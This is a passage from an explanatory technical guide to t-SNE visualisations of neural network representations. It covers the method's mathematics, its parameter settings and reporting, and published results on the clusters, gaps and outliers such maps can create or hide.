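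In the CIFAR-10 network, the classes overlap at layers 14 and 18, start to form groups by layer 30, and are well separated at layer 60, the output. Cats and dogs remain connected as late as layer 56. Hoyt and Owen also trained a probe at each layer, and its accuracy on test images hardly improved after layer 30. The later layers therefore seem to have rearranged information that was already there, and the clearer separation is not evidence that the network had learned more about cats. The network still labels 88 of 1,000 test cats as dogs, and some of these cats lie at one end of the dog cluster.

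Layer 60 contains the ten class probabilities, so its map mostly repeats the predictions. A map of the layer before the output better shows what the predictions are based on, and maps of a few earlier layers can reveal distinctions that the network later drops.

For a convolutional layer, the analyst also has to choose whether to flatten the output or average each channel over the grid. Flattening ResNet-50's last 7 by 7 grid, which has 2,048 channels, gives 100,352 numbers per image, and photographs of two similar cats can end up far apart if the cats are on opposite sides of the frame. Averaging leaves 2,048 numbers and removes most of that difference. With a transformer, the analyst can use the classification token or the average of the patch tokens.

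### Choosing the inputs

A network can fit its training data much better than new data, so a map of the training data may show a separation that new data lack. *DO-PI-EATCNet* (Shen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that uses EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, to recognise whether a person is imagining a movement of the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue. The paper maps the next-to-last layer for the training data and for a session that the network had not seen. The four classes form fairly distinct groups in the training map, but the groups in the test map are looser and overlap, mainly between classes that the network also confuses. The network's average accuracy on the unseen sessions is 84.4%, lower than the training map alone would suggest.

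Separate t-SNE runs produce unrelated coordinates, so a position in one panel cannot be compared with the same position in the other. To compare training and test inputs directly, the analyst can run t-SNE once on both sets and give them different symbols. Alternatively, the analyst can map the training inputs first and add the test inputs afterwards. Kobak and Berens (2019) do this in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* by finding each new point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space and placing the point at their median position on the map. An input unlike anything in the training set still gets a place among the training points, which can be misleading.

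The EEG paper also shows why a caption should state what each dot represents. Shen and colleagues describe the plotted representations as "segment-level" but write that each point is one trial. If the dots are segments and a trial contributes several, a tight cluster may come from a single trial.

Computing time once limited the number of inputs. Exact t-SNE compares every pair of points, and van der Maaten and Hinton, who introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), considered it infeasible for many more than 10,000. They plotted 6,000 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. Kobak and Berens later used a faster approximation to map a million points in 29 minutes on a four-core computer. Many analysts still take a sample because large maps are hard to read. *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025), which studies a network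 that reads lips, uses 500 random samples for each mouth shape. Sampling classes equally makes rare ones visible but hides how rare they are, so the caption should describe the sampling.

### Reducing the dimensions first

Most analysts shorten the representations with principal component analysis (PCA) before running t-SNE. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few dozen of these directions, called components. Van der Maaten and Hinton keep 30 to save time and suppress some noise. Hoyt and Owen keep 50, as do Kobak and Berens, who found that this step had little influence on their maps.

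Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE can hide a rare group. Suppose that 1% of the inputs are shifted by 10 units in one direction, and that the other variation in that direction has a variance of 1. The shift adds only $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 10^2 = 0.99$, for a total variance of 1.99. If 50 other directions have a variance above 2, keeping 50 components removes the group's distinguishing feature, even though the group lies ten standard deviations away. Running t-SNE again with more components is a simple check. It also helps to report the share of variance retained. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, for example, reports that 500 components kept 88% of the variance in a set of gene measurements.

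PCA does not use the labels. Selecting features by how well they separate the labels would build the separation into the map before t-SNE starts.

### From distances to affinities

Let $x_i$ be the representation of input $i$, after PCA if there was any. For each point $i$, t-SNE converts the distances to all other points into shares that sum to one:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

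These shares, called affinities, fall off along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ sets the width of the curve around point $i$.

If a point has three neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and the bandwidth is 1, the three exponentials are $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.753, gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

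The analyst does not choose the bandwidths directly but sets a single perplexity for the whole map. A point's perplexity is

$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i},$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of its affinities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If $k$ neighbours have equal affinities and the rest have none, the perplexity is exactly $k$, so it works as a smooth count of neighbours. In the example, the entropy is $0.25 + 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.79$ and the perplexity is $2^{0.79}$, or about 1.7. The point has three neighbours, but the nearest one dominates.

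If the analyst sets the perplexity to 2, the program has to widen the curve. It finds the bandwidth by repeatedly halving the search range. Bandwidths of 2, 1.5 and 1.25 give perplexities of 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, which are all too high, and the search settles at a bandwidth of about 1.16. The affinities are then 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04.

The program repeats this search for every point, so points in sparse regions get wider curves than points in dense regions. If the three neighbours were twice as far away, the bandwidth would double and the affinities would stay the same. The affinities therefore don't preserve how spread out a region was, which affects how one should interpret the size of a cluster.

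The affinity of $i$ for $j$ usually differs from that of $j$ for $i$, so t-SNE combines the two:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n},$$

where $n$ is the number of points. If the example's four points are the whole dataset and the nearest neighbour's affinity in return is 0.55, the pair gets $(0.81 + 0.55)/8 = 0.17$. All the $p_{ij}$ together sum to one. This step also keeps outliers in play. Even a point far from everything else has affinities that sum to one before the two directions are combined, so its position on the map still matters to the result.

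### Affinities in the plane

Every input also has a position $y_i$ on the map, and t-SNE computes affinities between these positions with a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l} w_{kl}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}.$$

This is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is where the "t" in t-SNE comes from. Its tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's. At a distance of 3, $w$ is 0.1, whereas the Gaussian weight $e^{-9}$ used by t-SNE's predecessor is about 0.0001.

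The heavy tails make up for the lack of room in the plane. If points fill a ten-dimensional space evenly, 1,023 times as many lie between distances 1 and 2 from a given point as lie within distance 1. In the plane, that outer ring has only three times the area of the inner disc. A map that kept the small distances accurate would have to place moderately distant points much too far out. With a Gaussian in the plane, many weak attractions would pull those points back and crush everything together in the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

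In the hand calculation with bandwidth 1, the nearest neighbour's affinity is about 55 times that of the third neighbour. Suppose we ignore all other points and place the nearest neighbour at distance 1 on the map, where $w = 0.5$. The third neighbour must then be at a distance of about 10.4 for its weight to be 55 times smaller. It was only three times as far away as the nearest neighbour in the original space, so t-SNE can turn a modest difference in distance into a wide gap.

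### Moving the points

The program looks for positions at which the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$ as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Each logarithm is weighted by $p_{ij}$, so separating close neighbours on the map increases the loss more than placing distant points close together. The method therefore prioritises preserving neighbourhoods over large distances.

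Substituting the formula for $q_{ij}$ splits the cost into two parts, plus a constant:

$$C = \text{const} - \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log w_{ij} + \log\sum_{k\neq l} w_{kl}.$$

The first part gets smaller when pairs with a high $p_{ij}$ move together, so it acts as an attraction between neighbours. The second gets smaller when any two points move apart, so it acts as a repulsion between all pairs. For a single point, the gradient is

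$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,w_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j).$$

At each step, the program moves the points a little against the gradient. If $p_{ij}$ is 0.17 and $q_{ij}$ is 0.05, points $i$ and $j$ are too far apart, and the pair's term in the gradient pulls them together. If $q_{ij}$ is larger than $p_{ij}$, the term pushes them apart. The program also carries over part of the previous step as momentum, which speeds up the search.

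For the first part of the run, most programs multiply all the $p_{ij}$ by a constant, a trick called early exaggeration. This makes the attractions much stronger than the repulsions, so neighbours gather into tight clumps with empty space between them, and the clumps can move past one another to better positions. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and the usual default is now 12 for 250 steps out of 1,000.

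### Which settings change the target

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) points out that the step size, early exaggeration and momentum don't change the cost function. They affect only which local minimum (an arrangement that no small movement improves) the program reaches and how quickly. The same is true of the starting positions and the random seed. Perplexity, the number of principal components and the distance measure do change the cost function, because they change the $p_{ij}$.

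The final loss is a fair way to choose between runs with different seeds, but not between runs with different perplexities. The distance measure is easy to overlook. The lip-reading study uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two representations and ignores their lengths, so a representation and the same representation multiplied by two count as identical. Under the usual Euclidean distance, they may be far apart.

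### Perplexity

Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend a perplexity between 5 and 50, and most programs default to 30 or 50. The exact value within that range often matters little. On a set of 23,822 mouse brain cells, Kobak and Berens got similar maps with 20, 50 and 80. At 238, 1% of the number of cells, related cell types moved together into larger groups, but some of the fine detail disappeared. For datasets of this size, they recommend averaging the affinities computed at perplexity 30 with those at $n/100$, where $n$ is the number of data points. For much larger datasets, where a perplexity of $n/100$ takes too long to compute, they keep the perplexity at 30.

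The perplexity should also suit the smallest group of interest. In a group of 20, each point has only 19 others to count as neighbours. At a perplexity of 140, the program must widen the curves until many points outside the group count too, and these pull the group towards other clusters. Kobak and Berens saw small, very distinct cell types end up in the middle of a map for this reason. The number of points also sets a practical upper limit. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), most implementations keep only about three times as many neighbours as the perplexity, so a perplexity of 50 needs more than 150 points to work as intended.

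It helps to show the map at several perplexities. *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology* (2025) maps the 32-number representations of about 30,000 neurons at perplexity 300, following the $n/100$ rule. It then repeats the map at 30, 100 and 1,000, and with two other methods, to show that the interpretation does not depend on one setting.

Some researchers instead tune the perplexity until the map looks right. *J-PLUS* (2026), which searches a sky survey for unusual objects, favoured values that grouped objects of the same known type. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) compares perplexities of 30 and 50 partly by silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. The *J-PLUS* approach is sensible for finding new objects near known ones. But if an analyst picks the perplexity that best separates two classes,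 the separation is partly a result of that choice and is weak evidence about the network.

Van der Maaten and Hinton consider picking the best of several runs much less of a problem than picking the model that does best on a test set, because a map is meant to show the data at hand, not to predict new data. That is reasonable when "best" means the lowest value of the t-SNE objective. The lip-reading study ran t-SNE three times and chose plots for their low objective value, for how well they preserved neighbourhoods and for visual appeal. Visual appeal is harder to defend as a criterion.

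### Starting positions and the random seed

With random starting positions, each seed gives a different map. The clusters may have the same members each time, but their arrangement is largely arbitrary. Kobak and Berens describe this weakness as well known, citing *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a 2016 guide by Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, and recommend starting from the first two principal components instead. This makes the map reproducible and arranges the clusters more meaningfully, without making the neighbourhoods less accurate. The starting values must be tiny, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001, or the program may not reach a good solution.

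A t-SNE map initialized with PCA takes its broad layout from PCA. If a PCA plot and the t-SNE map both place cats to the left of automobiles, their agreement is not independent evidence for that arrangement. A small group of points can also start in the wrong place because it contributes little to the first two principal components.

Hoyt and Owen used the same random seed for every layer, which makes the maps somewhat easier to compare but does not align them. Kobak and Berens align two maps by starting the second from positions in the first. If an analyst does the same from layer to layer, a shift in a cluster's position is more likely to reflect a change in the representation.

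### Learning rate and number of steps

The learning rate sets the size of each step. According to *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026), too high a rate can spread the points almost evenly over a ball, and too low a rate can leave a dense cloud with a few outliers. *Impact of model parameter degeneracy on leptonic radiation models* (2025), a study of the spectra of distant galaxies, shows maps of one dataset at three learning rates. The clusters are poorly separated at a rate of 10, while the maps at 300 and 700 look almost the same.

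Kobak and Berens set the learning rate to $n/12$ whenever that exceeds the old default of 200, which gives 500 for 6,000 images. The widely used library scikit-learn keeps the factor of 4 in the gradient formula, which other programs leave out, so the equivalent rate there is $n/48$, or 125. A caption that gives a learning rate without naming the software is therefore ambiguous by a factor of four.

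If the points are still moving when the program stops, the map depends on when it stopped. Running twice as many steps and comparing the two maps is an easy way to check for this.

### The settings in a study of melanoma slides

The melanoma study, *An evaluation of pathology foundation models with weakly supervised learning*, compared six large pathology networks for predicting mutations in the BRAF gene and made a t-SNE map for each. It made the maps with scikit-learn, using 30 principal components, a perplexity of 140, a learning rate of 800, an early exaggeration of 50 and starting positions from PCA. The paragraph that lists these settings omits the number of points, the number of steps and the seed, though the seed matters less when the map starts from PCA.

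Each dot is one of the 20 patches per slide that received the most attention, so the 740 test slides give about 14,800 dots. For that many dots, the perplexity of 140 is very close to Kobak and Berens's $n/100$, but the learning rate is about 2.6 times their $n/48$, and the early exaggeration is four times the usual default. These two higher values aren't necessarily mistakes, and because the paper reports them, anyone with the data can test whether they affect the maps.

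In most of the maps, the dots group by the collection the slide came from, not by mutation. The paper suggests that differences in scanners and staining may explain this. The maps for two networks, H-Optimus-1 and UNI2-h, also contain some groups of patches with the mutation from more than one collection.

The choice of patches limits these findings. In one of the three collections, slides have between 380 and 105,792 patches, so the maps leave out almost all of the tissue. A model trained to predict the mutation selected the patches they do include, and a random sample might group differently. Twenty patches from one slide also share a stain and scanner, so a small cluster may come from a single slide. Colouring the dots by slide would show whether it does.

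### UMAP

UMAP uses the same kind of attraction between neighbours as t-SNE but a different repulsion, which Kobak and Berens found roughly equivalent to running t-SNE with an exaggeration of 4 throughout. UMAP maps therefore tend to have more compact clusters with more white space between them. UMAP's main settings are the number of neighbours, which works like perplexity, and a minimum distance, which controls how tightly points pack together. On two datasets, Kobak and Berens's own t-SNE maps preserved both neighbourhoods and large distances better than UMAP did. They attribute much of UMAP's apparent advantage in arranging clusters faithfully, the reason some researchers prefer it, to poorly chosen t-SNE settings. They also found that UMAP's large-scale layout sometimes depended strongly on the seed. Settings need to be reported for either method, and a pattern that appears in both is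 less likely to be a product of either one.

### What the caption should state

A reader needs the following details to judge or reproduce a t-SNE figure. Any that do not fit in the caption can go in the methods section.

- The network and the layer, and how the analyst turned the layer's output into one list of numbers per input.
- What one dot stands for, such as an image, a patch, a patient or a segment of a recording.
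- Whether the inputs are training or held-out data, how many there are, and how the analyst sampled them.
- Any selection or scaling of features, the number of principal components kept and the share of variance they retain.
- The distance measure and the perplexity, with the other perplexities tried and the reason for the choice.
- The starting positions, the random seed and the number of runs, with the rule for choosing among them.
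- The learning rate, the number of steps, and the strength and duration of early exaggeration, as well as any exaggeration kept on afterwards.
- The software and its version.
- What the colours mean, and whether the labels played any part before the colouring.

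## What clusters, distances and outliers in a t-SNE map mean

Even with sensible settings, a t-SNE map can mislead, because people tend to assume its clusters, gaps and stray dots are features of the representations themselves. Mathematicians have proved that clearly separated clusters in the data appear as clusters in the map. But a map can also show clear clusters when the data have weak ones or none, and it can hide clusters and outliers that the data contain.

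### What the guarantees cover

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration. Write $\alpha$ for the exaggeration factor and $h$ for the learning rate. They assume that any two points in the same cluster have an affinity above a certain minimum, that all points start very close to the origin, and that for every point $i$

$$\frac{1}{100} \le \alpha h \sum_{j \text{ in the same cluster}} p_{ij} \le \frac{9}{10}.$$

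Each cluster then shrinks exponentially on the map until its diameter is at most

$$c\,h\Big(\alpha \sum_{j \text{ in other clusters}} p_{ij} + \frac1n\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The better the data separate the clusters, the lower the affinities between them and the tighter the clumps.

Linderman and Steinerberger recommend an $\alpha$ of about $n/10$ and an $h$ of about 1. For 10,000 points, that means an exaggeration of 1,000 and a learning rate of 1, whereas most programs have used 12 and 200. The condition depends only on the product of the two, and by their estimate the usual settings satisfy it up to roughly 20,000 points. The usual settings can also violate it on small datasets. A point's affinities add up to about $1/n$, so the usual product of 2,400 exceeds the upper limit when there are fewer than about 2,700 points.

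This theorem shows that clusters in the map are small, but not that they stay apart. Linderman and Steinerberger only argue that two clusters are extremely unlikely to shrink to the same spot from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, prove that t-SNE separates round clusters that are far enough apart in the data, and show that it can recover part of the structure when they are not. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* describes one such case, two round clouds of different widths around the same centre. The map contains a cluster made up mostly of points from the inner cloud, but there is no guarantee for the outer one.

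Both guarantees describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, but published maps go through hundreds more steps. In an example with 10,000 handwritten digits, Linderman and Steinerberger found that early exaggeration did nearly all the clustering and that the later steps mostly rearranged it. They also show that t-SNE in this phase behaves like spectral clustering, an older method that groups points by analysing the links between neighbours. Finding the same groups with both methods is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

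### Broken lines and grids

The guarantees assume clustered data, so they do not cover data that form a continuum. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, mapped 2,000 points from a straight line, with a perplexity of 5. The line split into many separate pieces from both random and PCA starting positions, and the breaks fell in different places. Anyone who saw only the map would count groups that don't exist. A network that estimates age might well arrange faces along such a line, in which case gaps in the t-SNE map would not mark age groups.

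The loss, leaving out a constant, was −5.482 from the random start and −5.476 from PCA, although the PCA map preserved the line better. The map with the lowest loss is therefore not always the most faithful. Haridas and Murray also computed the loss for the unbroken line drawn in the plane, which was much worse at −1.123. Much of that gap arises because they left the line at its original length. By a rough calculation, stretching it a hundredfold would bring the loss to about −5.1, only slightly worse than for the broken versions.

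In two of nine runs from random starts, t-SNE twisted a square grid of 400 points and split it into two well-separated pieces, and all nine runs produced smaller splits. The perplexity was 4, below the usual range, which probably makes splits more common. But Linderman and Steinerberger also got a tangled line with the default settings of a standard program.

Haridas and Murray trace such results to the loss function. They argue that, for data with rotational symmetry, a general form of the t-SNE loss has zero gradient at infinitely many different arrangements, some of which contain false clusters. The argument depends on two conjectures that nobody has proved in full. A run also may not end at one of these arrangements, because the slightest movement may lead to a lower loss.

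### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Clusters can also be real but much weaker than they look. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain this from the formula for the affinities. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between points $i$ and $j$, and add a constant $C$ to every squared distance:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

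The factor with $C$ cancels. Because the perplexity depends only on the affinities, the program also settles on the same bandwidth $\sigma_i$ as before.

The three neighbours in the earlier hand calculation, at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, have the same affinities as neighbours at squared distances 101, 104 and 109. The farthest neighbour is three times as far away as the nearest in the first case, but only 4% farther in the second, where the distances are 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44.

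To construct a dataset with the larger distances, we can give each point a new coordinate of its own, in which it has the value $\sqrt{C/2}$ and all other points have zero. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ in two of the new coordinates, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance. Rescaling all the distances also leaves the affinities unchanged.

### One map for strong and weak clusters

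Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of a clustering with the silhouette score. For point $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}},$$

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for compact, distant clusters, around 0 when there is hardly any separation, and negative when points are closer to another cluster than to their own.

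Suppose all distances within two clusters are 1 and all distances between them are 3. The silhouette score is $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04. The affinities stay the same, so t-SNE can produce the same maps from either set of distances.

The general theorem combines shrinking and shifting. Replace every squared distance by

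$$(1-t)^2 d_{ij}^2 + t, \qquad 0 \le t < 1.$$

At $t = 0$ this is the original dataset. As $t$ approaches 1, all the distances approach 1 and the silhouette score approaches 0. The score changes continuously, while the affinities stay the same. So if a dataset has a positive silhouette score, then for every smaller positive score there is another dataset that t-SNE cannot distinguish from it at any perplexity. In the most extreme case, a map with a score of 1 minimizes the loss for datasets whose scores range from 1 down almost to 0.

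Bergam and colleagues made such an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They divided all the squared distances by the largest one, multiplied the results by a small number and added 1. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets look practically identical, but the impostor's clusters are far less separated in a plot of the pairwise distances.

Very different maps can likewise come from nearly identical data. Shrinking and shifting any two datasets makes the points in each almost equidistant. The two datasets are then almost the same, but each still produces the same maps as before. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by about 1% in several ways and got very different maps. They designed the changes to have this effect, and random noise is unlikely to produce any particular map. But high-dimensional data are often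 close to equidistant, so a small change in preprocessing may affect the map more than one would expect.

### What the silhouette score misses

Two groups can have a low silhouette score and still be easy to tell apart. For example, two round Gaussian clusters in 2,048 dimensions, the length of a ResNet-50 representation, might have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 20 apart. The average squared distance is $2 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}096$ within a cluster and $4{,}096 + 20^2 = 4{,}496$ between clusters. Typical distances are therefore about 64 and 67, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.05. But the centres are 20 standard deviations apart along the line between them, so a probe could separate the clusters almost perfectly.

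The shared 4,096 is noise from 2,048 directions and doesn't affect the t-SNE map. The remaining 400 is about three times the typical scatter of the squared distances within a cluster. A map with two clear clusters would exaggerate the relative distances but group the points correctly. This is also why the guarantee of Arora and colleagues can cover clusters whose centres are fairly close together. According to *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, it applies to round Gaussian clusters whose centres are about $d^{1/4}$ standard deviations apart in $d$ dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 2,048 dimensions, $d^{1/4}$ is 6.7.

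The same defence applies to the impostor datasets. Bergam and colleagues stress that adding one constant to all squared distances preserves the order of the neighbours. The version with one new coordinate per point also keeps all the original coordinates. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a constant may help to filter out high-dimensional noise. When they sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension rose, but the map changed little.

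Methods that try to preserve all pairwise distances do badly when those distances are nearly equal. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, mapped 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. Multidimensional scaling, which is one such method, produced a fuzzy cloud because the distances were nearly all the same. In the t-SNE map, small clusters matched topics such as individual countries.

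The impostor argument also applies less to representations with few dimensions. An exact impostor of $n$ points generally needs $n-1$ dimensions, which means 2,637 for the blood cells instead of 50. Hundreds of photographs with 16 numbers each can't be nearly equidistant. Running PCA first breaks the exact invariance, but for 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with very different silhouette scores and similar maps after PCA.

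A cluster in a t-SNE map is reasonable evidence that the network represents those images as neighbours. Because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, the map is poor evidence that the network also represents them as far from other images. A paper that claims such separation needs distances from the full representation.

### One point that hides two clusters

A t-SNE map can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the map, while a PCA plot hardly changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

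If the standard deviation is 1 in every direction, two points in the same cluster have a squared distance of about 4,000. The added point, at the mean, has a squared distance of about 2,000 from each of them, plus a little for the distance between the clusters, so it is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. By a rough calculation, it gets about half of each point's affinity at a perplexity of 30. To keep the perplexity at 30, the program widens the curves until the other half is spread over hundreds of points, which makes the difference between the clusters much fainter. At a perplexity of 1, the added point gets all the affinity. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE then can't distinguish a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 from one with no clusters at all.

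They repeated the attack on 2,225 BBC news articles covering five topics, with each article represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. To link different topics, they made each added point by averaging the centre of a large group of articles with ten randomly chosen articles. Adding 220 such points roughly halved the map's silhouette score, calculated for the original articles only. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

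These points were placed to distort the map, and ordinary data may contain nothing like them. An analyst can check for such points by counting how many inputs share the same nearest neighbour in the full representation. If one input is the nearest neighbour of hundreds of others, it makes sense to run t-SNE again without it.

Even without an attack, t-SNE can miss clusters. Haridas and Murray report that Yang and colleagues (2021) found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show, whatever the perplexity or optimisation method. These datasets did not meet the conditions of the guarantee by Arora and colleagues.

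### Cluster sizes and the distances between clusters

The width of a cluster on the map is a poor guide to how varied its members are, because t-SNE adapts its bandwidths to each region. If 500 cats and 500 automobiles are far apart, and the automobiles are arranged exactly like the cats but with every distance ten times as large, the target similarities within the two groups are the same, so they don't make either cluster wider on the map. A cluster's area depends largely on how many points it contains, since every point repels every other.

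Distances between clusters have a similar problem. With a bandwidth of 1, a point at distance 50 gets a weight of $e^{-1{,}250}$ and a point at distance 500 gets $e^{-125{,}000}$. A computer rounds both to zero. Moving a distant cluster ten times farther away therefore doesn't change the affinities, so its distance on the map must come from something else, such as the starting positions or the repulsion between points. De Bodt and colleagues warn that distances between clusters on the map do not indicate distances in the data, and they recommend leaving tick marks off the axes because they encourage readers to measure distances.

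A gap between two clusters is unreliable evidence that no data lie between them. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. They point out that someone with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two, which makes the populations look more separate than they are. Similarly, an ambiguous photograph could appear in the middle of the cat cluster even if the network's representation of it lies halfway between the cats and the automobiles.

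### Why t-SNE pulls outliers in

An auditor cannot rely on a t-SNE map to show how far an unusual input lies from the rest of the data. Bergam and colleagues define an outlier's extremity as the width of the empty gap between it and all other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that once a t-SNE run has fully converged, an outlier's extremity on the map cannot exceed about 3.27, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of points grows, however far away the outlier is in the data.

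The reason is that t-SNE normalises each point's affinities, so even an outlier's combined affinities add up to at least $1/(2n)$. On the map, suppose that the other points have a diameter of $\beta$ and that the outlier is at least $\gamma$ away from all of them. For large $n$, its affinities there add up to at most about

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\beta^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 30$, this is $0.11/n$, far below the required $0.5/n$. The attraction is stronger than the repulsion, so the outlier moves inwards. The total attraction and total repulsion would be equal at a distance of about 1.4 diameters. The proven limit is higher because the proof must allow for forces that differ in direction and strength.

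The theorem alone is not very worrying, because a dot three diameters from everything else would still look like an extreme outlier. The experiments are more worrying, because Bergam and colleagues seldom saw an extremity above 0.2, and some outliers ended up among the other points. In a test on 5,050 records of financial activity, all 50 fraudulent records were outliers in the data by their measure. PCA kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles left the five topic clusters intact, because t-SNE did not place the outliers far from the other points. UMAP also hid outliers and tended to place them deeper inside the clusters.

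t-SNE's resistance to outliers helps readers see the main groups despite some bad data. To find unusual inputs, it is better to calculate each input's distance to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour in the full representation. Colouring the dots by that distance shows how isolated each input is, which the map's layout can hide.

### When the best map is a single point

The t-SNE loss can be lowest for a useless map. If all points in a dataset are equidistant, every pair has the same affinity. A map with all the dots on one spot also gives every pair the same affinity, so its loss is zero. With more than three points, no other map has zero loss, because at most three points in the plane can be equidistant. Putting all the dots on one spot is also optimal for any dataset if the perplexity is set to $n-1$ or more.

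In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel extend this to random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant. They prove that if all bandwidths have the same fixed value, any map with the lowest possible loss puts almost all the points in a ball whose radius shrinks towards zero as the numbers of dimensions and points grow together. Dots that lie together in such a map need not be neighbours in the data.

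Ordinary runs usually look better, partly because the program doesn't use a fixed bandwidth. At a perplexity of 30, it narrows the curves until slight differences in distance make the affinities unequal. It also stops at a local minimum, which may keep clusters apart even when a collapsed map would have a lower loss. Plotting software hides some of the collapse as well by enlarging a tiny map to fill the figure.

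Li and Mossel suggest that local minima could reconcile their theorem with the guarantee of Arora and colleagues. Another explanation they offer is that t-SNE separates clusters but loses the structure inside them, and their experiments mostly support this. They took 1,000 random points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. The final map showed the caps as two clusters, but when they coloured the dots by another coordinate, the colours were mixed throughout each cluster. A dot's position inside a cluster may therefore mean nothing, even when the cluster is real.

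### Maps as a source of hypotheses

De Bodt and colleagues describe a long-running dispute about such maps. Some critics compare them to art or to reading tea leaves and want researchers to stop using them. Defenders see them as a tool for exploring data and think any findings need separate confirmation. The review's 21 authors side with the defenders. They include developers of UMAP and of t-SNE software, so they have a stake in the dispute, but they give examples of maps revealing duplicate samples, wrong labels, and clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. They also note that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, even though these algorithms force every point into a group, which can distort the data more than a map does.

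Measurements on four datasets support a limited use of t-SNE. It was the best of six methods at keeping each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling were better at preserving the overall pattern of distances. On 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and did not show the continuous development that two other methods showed. Anyone who suspects a continuum therefore has reason to plot the data with another kind of method too.

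De Bodt and colleagues advise against running a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional positions, because it would pick up the map's distortions. They also advise against using a map to support definitive statements about the data. The theorems are consistent with this advice, because under them t-SNE may suggest groups but cannot measure their strength or the distance between them.

The table applies to maps made with ordinary settings. Each permitted reading is a hypothesis about the chosen layer and the plotted inputs.

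| Feature of the map | What a reader may infer | What a reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Many of these inputs are probably near neighbours in the representation | That the group is compact or strongly separated, or that it isn't a piece of a continuum |
| No visible clusters | This run did not separate any groups | That the representation contains no groups |
| Gap | Few close neighbours probably lie on opposite sides | That the space between is empty, or that a wider gap means a bigger difference |
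| Size of a cluster | Roughly how many of the plotted inputs it contains | How varied those inputs are |
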